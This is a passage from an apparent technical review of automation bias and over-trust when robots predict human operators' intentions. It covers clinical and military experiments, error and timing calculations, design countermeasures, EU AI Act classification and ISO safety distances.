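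Recording the person's own answer before showing the aid's can give a closer measure of over-trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* counts the initially correct judgments that people abandon for the system's wrong ones, a measure that an earlier review had proposed. This excludes cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway. It doesn't fully settle Alberdi's objection, because a person may have been right but unsure.

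### Trials in medicine

*Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a meta-analysis of aids for clinical tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%. If 20 in 100 clinicians would misjudge a case on their own, about 25 in 100 would misjudge it after wrong advice.

Some later experiments found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

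| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the trust came from them. The radiologists were also reading for an experiment, with no patient waiting for the result.

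*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

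Across six cases, doctors with error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered accuracy there by about 29 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger. The trial measured the harm that errors do to people who have an aid. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better without one.

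*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect among people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. The readers had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to mislead.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

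*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a defence study in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

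People who knew the least about AI changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The measure included every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a rate of 25% could reflect more automation bias or simply more willingness to listen. Participants also had good reason to listen, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance. Changes of answer were about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but these rounds combined several difficulties and always came last, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure alone.

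Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and did separate correct advice from incorrect advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
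| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong AI answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Even 18.2% understates how easily wrong advice swayed people, because someone who starts with the wrong answer can't be misled into it. If people's first answers were about as accurate as their answers during practice, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a ninth of the cadets'.

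Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Timing may also contribute, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after ChatGPT had given many people their first experience of a fluent machine that makes mistakes. The cadets were also better at the task. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. They did not test errors of omission.

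### How the 2010 account has held up

The mammography experiment and the trial with trained doctors both support Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that expertise gives incomplete protection. Divided attention looks less essential to complacency than they suggest, because the radiologists followed wrong suggestions when reading mammograms was their only task.

The way researchers recruit participants may also make automation bias look worse than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine paid workers on Amazon's crowdworking site for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by hurrying. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the few studies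 that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. An assembly worker whose job suffers when the tool is wrong is more like these experts.

In a 2007 meta-analysis of experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops being a net benefit when its reliability falls to about 70%. Another meta-analysis, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, puts the threshold at around 75%. It also reports that people depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but may still depend on it below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it.

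In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people became less aware of the situation and recovered less well when the machine failed. Robots that act outright instead of suggesting may carry the same risk. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work, where the whole system's behaviour is hard to deduce from its parts. The pattern probably holds for work as simple as a workbench with one robot, but it may not hold in a fighter cockpit.

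### When the operator is the authority

All the evidence in the last four subsections concerns advice about the world. Earlier sections described the experiments that come closest to testing over-trust in predictions of intent, but each experiment leaves out something essential.

| What the machine judged or predicted | Kind of judgment | What the experiment shows about over-trust |
|---|---|---|
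| The category of a mammogram, or a patient's diagnosis | The world | How much wrong advice lowers accuracy |
| Whose aircraft it is | The world | How often people adopt wrong advice |
| Which fruit a customer will order | Intent | Little; the robot made real mistakes but waited for the order before grasping |
| That a person will press a key | Intent, assumed in advance | People could not resist the muscle stimulation, whatever they believed |
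| What a writer will type next | Partly intent | Suggested text can shift opinions, even when people know about possible bias |

None of these experiments deliberately included wrong predictions of a settled intent and counted how often people went along with them. The concern about over-trust in intent prediction is therefore based almost entirely on studies of other subjects.

Over-trust is likely to be lower with intent predictions, because a radiologist has to check a suggestion against a difficult image, while an operator who wants a screwdriver can see immediately that a wrench is wrong. An error rate close to the inexperienced mammogram readers' 80% would be surprising among operators who have made up their minds and have time to object.

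The advantage disappears when the operator has no time to use it. People need about 384 ms on average to recognise a signal and respond, so a robot that announces an action and completes it within 300 ms gives them no real chance to object. An experimenter who counts only the outcome would record the lack of objection as over-trust, although the operator may have disagreed.

Operators who are still deciding have nothing to check the prediction against and may simply take the tool they are offered. This does harm only when that tool is worse than the one they would have chosen.

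Operators may also wrongly remember choosing what the machine did. Kasahara and colleagues left choice out of their experiment because of this risk. If this happens with a robot's offers, operators will report that its wrong predictions were right, and designers may train the system on those reports.

Correct predictions can also mislead operators, who know best what they want but can be wrong about what the task needs. Suppose a nurse reaches for the wrong syringe, and a robot correctly infers which one the nurse wants and hands it over. The nurse may take the robot's readiness as a sign that the choice was right, when the robot has only followed the nurse's mistaken choice and sped up the error.

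### Rejecting good predictions

People can also trust a machine too little, and military accidents illustrate both errors. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in the automated identification systems and a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

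Trust tends to fall sharply after a machine's first failure and recover slowly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but mostly relied on themselves.

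It is easy to overcount how often people reject advice. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of rounds for both the public and the cadets, and conclude that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But only about half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so in most of the supposed rejections their first answer probably already agreed with the advice and they had nothing to change.

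An operator who rejects a correct prediction of their intent loses the time it would have saved, and perhaps more if the robot has to back away first. Some rejections look mistaken but are sound, because the operator changed their mind after the machine made its prediction. Others may be a way of keeping control, as with the participants who preferred a robot that waited for orders.

### A test with deliberately wrong predictions

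Questionnaires can't replace a test of behaviour. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not track the aid's accuracy.

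Designers can adapt the mammography experiment to intent prediction. Suppose 24 operators work at a bench with a robot that hands them any of six tools.

1. Before each trial, a screen that the robot has no access to shows the operator which tool to get. This fixes the intent, so the experimenter knows whether a prediction is right.
2. Each operator does 20 trials without predictions, half at the start of the session and half at the end, to balance the effect of practice.
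3. The robot then makes 20 correct predictions in a row, so that the operator has a reason to trust it.
4. In the next 100 trials, it makes 81 correct predictions and 9 wrong ones, and stays silent in 10. The wrong and silent trials come at random moments.
5. The time between the robot's announcement and its action varies at random, for example between 0.3, 1 and 3 seconds.
6. The experimenter records objections, the tool the operator ends up using, and the time each trial takes. At the end of some trials, the operator also says which tool they had meant to take.

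The wrong predictions should resemble the system's real mistakes, such as choosing the tool next to the right one, because operators catch absurd predictions too easily. The silent trials reveal errors of omission if the task includes steps an operator could forget. Varying the time to object shows whether operators accept wrong predictions because they over-trust the system or because they have too little time to object. If they accept many wrong tools with 0.3 seconds to object and hardly any with 3 seconds, they need a longer warning more than greater caution. Researchers can measure how often operators misremember by comparing what operators say they meant to take with what the screen showed.

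Trials that assign operators a goal can't show how predictions affect operators who are undecided, so testing this requires a separate block of trials. In this block, three tools would work equally well, and the robot picks one at random but shows its choice in only half the trials. If operators take the chosen tool 33% of the time when they can't see the choice and 55% of the time when they can, seeing it changed what they did in about 22% of the trials where it was shown. Because the tools are equally good, these changes aren't errors and belong in a separate count.

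Showing nine wrong predictions to each of 24 operators gives 216 trials. If operators err on 40% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and somewhat wider in practice because trials from the same operator resemble each other.

### Calculating whether the aid helps

Let e₀ be the operators' error rate alone, e₁ their error rate when the aid is right, e₂ their error rate when it is wrong, and r the share of predictions that are right. The total error rate with the aid is

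E = r e₁ + (1 − r) e₂

Setting E equal to e₀ gives the reliability at which the aid neither helps nor harms:

r* = (e₂ − e₀) / (e₂ − e₁)

Suppose operators err on 10% of trials when working alone, 3% when an aid is right, and 40% when it is wrong. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, their error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%, about a third lower than when they work alone. If the aid is right less than about 81% of the time (30/37), operators make more errors than they would alone.

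| Share of predictions that are right | Total errors with the aid | Compared with 10% alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.9% | better |
| 90% | 6.7% | better |
| 81% | 10.0% | about the same |
| 75% | 12.3% | worse |
| 70% | 14.1% | worse |

At 90% reliability, the one trial in ten with a wrong prediction accounts for 4.0 of the 6.7 percentage points of error. If operators could tell right predictions from wrong ones, following every right one and doing as well on the other trials as they do alone, they would err on only 3.7% of trials, and the benefit of the predictions would nearly double. If they were instead suspicious of predictions in general, ignoring half of them whether right or wrong and performing as they do alone on those trials, they would err on about 8.4% and lose half the benefit.

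The threshold depends heavily on how well people perform without help, so an aid with the same reliability can help one group and harm another. Operators who err on 14% of trials alone would break even with an aid that is about 70% reliable, which happens to match Wickens and Dixon's estimate. In the X-ray study, feedback raised performance by 13.4 points when right and lowered it by 4.8 when wrong. On those figures, it would help overall if it was right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students.

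The formula treats e₂ as fixed, but it probably isn't, because operators learn to trust the aid. Suppose the designers raise the aid's reliability from 90% to 95%, and operators respond by checking less, so that they err on 80% of wrong predictions instead of 40%. The total error rate becomes 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 6.9%, slightly higher than before the improvement. For the same reason, results from a test in which 30% of predictions are wrong, as in the mammography experiment, can't simply be reweighted for a system that errs 2% of the time. Participants who see an error every few trials have a reason to stay alert that operators of the finished system will lack.

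## Limiting over-trust without losing the time saved

Designers can help operators catch wrong predictions, but most methods take time, which the predictions are usually meant to save.

Suppose a machine predicts its operator's next step correctly 80% of the time. A correct prediction saves 400 ms and a wrong one costs 200 ms, so the average gain is

0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200 = 280 ms

Wrong predictions lower the average time saved by only 40 ms, so a countermeasure that catches every error can recover at most 40 ms. If it adds more than 320 ms to each prediction, the team would do better with a machine that waits for commands.

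### Showing the inferred goal

Operators can't correct a wrongly inferred goal until they can tell what it is. When an arm under shared autonomy starts moving toward two objects that are close together, its movement looks much the same whichever object it has inferred as the goal, so the operator discovers a mistake late.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's path reveal the goal. At each moment, the robot chooses the movement a that maximises

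λL(a) + Q(a)

Q(a) increases as the movement brings the arm closer to the inferred goal. L(a) measures how clearly the movement points to that goal. It is the movement's log-probability if the person wanted the inferred goal, minus its log-probability if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. The weight λ sets how much clarity matters. When λ is zero, the arm heads straight for the goal, and at higher values it swings out to the side, away from the other object.

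In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two neighbouring targets, and the program paused halfway to ask which target the robot had inferred. They answered correctly 54% of the time with the direct path, which is close to chance, and 96% of the time with a moderate weight on clarity.

Fifteen people then steered a real robot arm toward one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The clearer path reduced their joystick input by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. The extra 1.2 seconds is more than four times the 280 ms gain in the example above. Someone who finds a joystick tiring may accept the delay, but an assembly worker in a hurry probably won't.

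People steered less, presumably because they could see that the robot had understood them. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot is confidently wrong, when steering less would be a mistake. They acknowledge that people could find a clear, forceful movement toward the wrong object harder to ignore. Such a movement might alert them sooner, or it might just be harder to steer against.

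### Showing one goal or all of them

A screen can show the inferred goal without any detour. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people move groceries and recycling with a joystick-controlled arm. One display drew a box around the most likely target. Another drew boxes around all the candidates, with a label and a confidence score for each. Two other conditions gave similar information by voice, and in a fifth the arm helped but gave no feedback. All five conditions used the same software to infer the goal and move the arm.

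| | Likeliest target only | All candidates with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time during which the robot had the right goal | more than without feedback | more than without feedback |
| Changes in the inferred goal | fewer than without feedback | fewer than without feedback |
| Trust, shelving groceries | no significant change | no significant change |
| Trust, sorting recycling in a cluttered space | 5.5 out of 7, up from 4.6 | no significant change |
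| Preferred for shelving | 24% | 52% |
| Preferred for sorting | 48% | 16% |

Both displays helped the robot and the person agree on a goal, and neither was significantly better. The software inferred the goal partly from joystick input, so people who saw a box around the wrong object could push more clearly toward the right one. Only the simple display raised trust, and only in the cluttered task. One participant who had liked the confidence scores while shelving "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" in the cluttered task.

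That comment suggests the full display requires more attention in a crowded scene, but Belsare and colleagues report no standard measure of workload to confirm it. They also report no completion times, so it is unclear whether either display makes people faster. They did not deliberately show participants wrong predictions, so some of the higher trust in the sorting task could be over-trust.

Evidence from other kinds of advice also favours the simple display. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. An operator can check one box at a glance, but reading six percentages takes longer than reaching for the tool. Poorly calibrated percentages will also mislead the operators who do read them.

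### Requiring confirmation

A confirmation prompt stops a wrong prediction before it does any harm, if the operator reads it. If every prediction requires a 300 ms confirmation, operators who approve everything lose the 280 ms gain and end up 20 ms slower than with no prediction. Those who catch every mistake gain only 20 ms (0.8 × 400 − 300). A 300 ms confirmation is also optimistic, since people take about 384 ms on average to recognise a signal and respond. At that speed, even operators who caught every mistake would lose 64 ms per prediction.

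Confirmation makes more sense when mistakes are expensive. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, c the time a wrong one costs, t the time a confirmation takes, and k the share of wrong predictions that the operator catches. Asking for confirmation is then better than acting outright when

c > t / ((1 − p)k)

If p is 80%, t is 0.3 seconds and k is 90%, this is about 1.7 seconds. The next table applies these figures to three actions, where b is the time a correct prediction saves. The times are invented. The last two columns give the average gain compared with waiting for a command.

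| What the machine does | b | c | Acting outright | Asking for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to move | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | +0.28 s | +0.02 s |
| Fetches a tool | 5 s | 10 s | +2.0 s | +3.5 s |
| Cuts a part that takes ten minutes to replace | 5 s | 600 s | −116 s | −8.3 s |

The robot should start moving without asking, because a prompt would take more time than the mistakes it prevents. It should ask before fetching the tool. Before cutting, it should wait for a command, because an operator who is prompted still approves one mistake in ten, and each wastes ten minutes. The operator should have to name the part to be cut, because it is too easy to press "yes" from habit.

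If habit leads operators to catch only half the mistakes, asking before fetching a tool still saves 2.7 seconds, but asking before the cut loses 56 seconds. Prompts for trivial actions may encourage this habit, which is another reason to leave them out. Designers can also recover some of the time by letting the robot plan its path and set off while the operator answers.

### Asking for the operator's choice first

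People who have already made a decision can compare the machine's answer with their own. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for techniques that make people think before they accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to limit over-trust in an online experiment with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the version, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

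When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct picks from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing closed less than half the gap. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, people followed the AI's errors 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be chance. The three techniques did not differ significantly, so the 30-second wait had no clear advantage over a click.

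Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing techniques did not reduce bias in psychiatric judgments of violence risk. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first presented a plan and a draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both or neither.

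People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked "what if" questions about changes, but not significantly fewer than people with no prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those with no prompts, which contradicts the unadjusted figures. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who were asked them accepted the most faulty drafts.

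Requiring operators to state their choice first largely defeats the purpose of predicting intent, because the machine then has a command and no longer needs a prediction. A designer can get most of the benefit by having the robot prepare without showing its prediction, then wait for the command. Operators can't over-trust a prediction they don't see, but this works only if they don't notice the preparation.

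Asking first as an occasional check also preserves most of the time saved. If asking takes 2 seconds and happens on one prediction in 20, it adds an average of 100 ms per prediction, which leaves 180 of the 280 ms saved.

### Returning control when no known goal fits

In the earlier bench example, the robot was 87% sure the operator wanted the screwdriver, but the operator was reaching for pliers, which weren't on the robot's list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by measuring how well each goal explains the operator's movements, not just how it compares with the other goals.

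Their measure, situational confidence, is roughly

κ = nd / 2w

where n is the number of movements so far, d is the number of directions the operator controls, and w is the total effort the movements have wasted if this is the goal. A small constant added to w keeps κ from becoming infinite when someone moves perfectly. The operator's share of control is 1/κ, or all of it if κ is 1 or less.

After two movements across the bench toward the pliers, each 3 units out of the way for the screwdriver, κ is (2 × 2)/(2 × 6), or 0.33, so the operator keeps full control despite the 87%. If the operator had headed almost straight for the screwdriver, wasting only half a unit in total, κ would be 4 and the robot would take three-quarters of the control.

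Eleven people tried the method on a simulated arm that they steered with a keyboard. With known goals, it performed about as well as ordinary blending. When people reached for an unknown goal or tried to pour from a cup, tasks the robot had no model of, they pressed fewer keys and strayed less from the intended path than with blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, as expected if the robot left the control to them. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with those too.

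The operator has nothing extra to do until the robot needs demonstrations, so the method should add little time, though Zurek and colleagues measured effort and accuracy rather than speed. They caution that a very clumsy operator pursuing a known goal can look like someone pursuing a new one. The robot would then withdraw its help from an operator who badly needs it. The method also can't detect when the robot has inferred the wrong known goal, such as the screwdriver when the operator is reaching for the wrench along a path that fits both equally well.

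### Training with system failures

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes seems to protect them less than letting them experience the mistakes. In the trial with doctors in Pakistan, planted errors lowered the doctors' accuracy even though they had received 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but not thoroughly enough to be sure of catching a wrong diagnosis.

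This training takes no time during the work itself, but its effect may fade over months of correct predictions. A designer could refresh it by occasionally replacing a correct prediction with a harmless wrong one. In the running example, each replacement loses the 400 ms saving and adds the 200 ms delay of a wrong prediction. Doing this once in every 100 predictions would add an average of about 6 ms per prediction, one of the smallest delays of any countermeasure. Operators should know about the practice, and it is suitable only for actions that are safe to get wrong.

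### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which names automation bias explicitly, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on the system), override its output, and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, objects that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator with 300 ms to object to a robot's action may be unable to counter automation bias even when fully aware of it.

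Whether an intent predictor counts as high-risk depends partly on its sensors. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers any AI system that infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly, including eye tracking, EEG and movement among the sources of biometric data. Merely detecting a gesture is exempt, but using it to infer an intention is not. On this reading, a camera that registers a moving hand falls under the definition only if software uses the movement to predict which tool the worker wants.

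A system that detects a drowsy driver is exempt because fatigue is a physical state. Systems that recognise only objects are also outside the definition, so it would not cover a robot that predicts the next step from the parts on the bench. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the draft guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

Providers can keep a listed system out of the high-risk category if they document why it qualifies for an exemption, unless the system profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling to include predicting a person's behaviour or movements, so a robot that learns each worker's habits may not qualify for the exemption.

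The workplace rules are stricter. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions only emotions, but the draft guidelines say it covers emotion recognition systems, a term that includes systems that infer intentions. So it is unclear whether an employer may use a worker's gaze to predict which tool they want if the only purpose is to save time. Detecting a truck driver's intent to brake is more likely to qualify for the safety exception, but would probably still be classed as high-risk.

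An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports. It postponed the high-risk duties but, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reversed nothing already in force. The table combines the new dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* with the date of the workplace ban from Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*

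| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The last row no longer covers industrial robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a list of products with their own safety laws, which removes the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the Commission can add similar requirements to the machinery rules.

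The exemption may not cover every robot that predicts intent. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. A robot that infers intentions from a worker's gaze could be high-risk because of what it infers, and Article 14 would then seem to apply.

### Protective distance around robots

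A robot that knows where a worker's hand is going could in theory work closer to it. But where the safety standards require a protective distance, a prediction alone can't shorten it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, describes several methods of keeping them safe. One of them, power and force limiting, permits contact between a moving robot and a person within set limits on force and pressure. Another, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to keep far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. The 2025 edition of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporated the specification's content. Leaving out allowances for sensor error and reach, the minimum distance for speed and separation monitoring is

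S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + D_s

Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, v_r the robot's speed toward the person, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, and D_s the distance it covers while stopping. The formula does not take the person's intent into account, and unless the system monitors the person's speed, the designer must assume that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second by the most direct route.

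Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, a worker could cover 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres, so they must stay at least 0.89 metres apart. If the designer relied on a prediction that the worker would stand still, the required distance would shrink to 0.25 metres, and a worker who unexpectedly stepped forward could reach the arm before it stopped.

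The designer would have to show that the predictor is dependable enough to serve as a safety function before relying on its predictions. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot, by comparison, made a wrong prediction for 44% of orders.

A prediction can still shorten the required distance indirectly. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second before the worker's predicted reach toward it, it can stop much faster, and the formula requires only about 0.31 metres. The formula uses the robot's actual speed, so it remains valid when the prediction is wrong. If the worker doesn't reach, the robot has slowed unnecessarily, but the worker is just as safe.

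### What to monitor after deployment

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and correct problems. For a system that predicts intent, four measures matter most.

| Measure | How to record it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong predictions | plant harmless errors, or occasionally ask operators what they meant to do | operators accept a growing share |
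| Time taken to veto | time every objection from the machine's announcement, including those that come too late | vetoes take nearly all the time available |
| Overrides | count how often operators stop, reverse or replace an action | a sudden rise, or a fall without better predictions |
| Calibration drift | group predictions by stated confidence and count how many were right | predictions made with 80% confidence are right much less often than 80% of the time |

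Counting the wrong predictions that operators accept doesn't show how much harm they do. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. Records should therefore include the harm each error caused, such as lost time or a damaged part, and whether the operator was in a hurry.

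Overrides can be a misleading measure of a machine's accuracy because operators don't catch every mistake. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong, and operators override 150 of those. Counting every other prediction as correct gives an accuracy of 85%. If operators become complacent and override only 50, the measured accuracy rises to 95%, although the machine is no better than before. Retraining the system on these records would also reinforce the mistakes that operators accepted.

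Hiding a random 5% of predictions, and not acting on them, avoids this problem because operators then show what they would have done anyway. In the running example, this loses an average of 14 ms per prediction. With 500 hidden predictions made at 80% confidence, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall in accuracy to 75%. Collecting those 500 takes 10,000 predictions, so a rarely used system may need to hide a larger share.

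The effect of drift in accuracy depends on the robot's action. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, a robot that only starts to move early still saves 190 ms per prediction. A robot that fetches tools without asking goes from saving 2 seconds per prediction to losing a quarter of a second, so it should start asking for confirmation.
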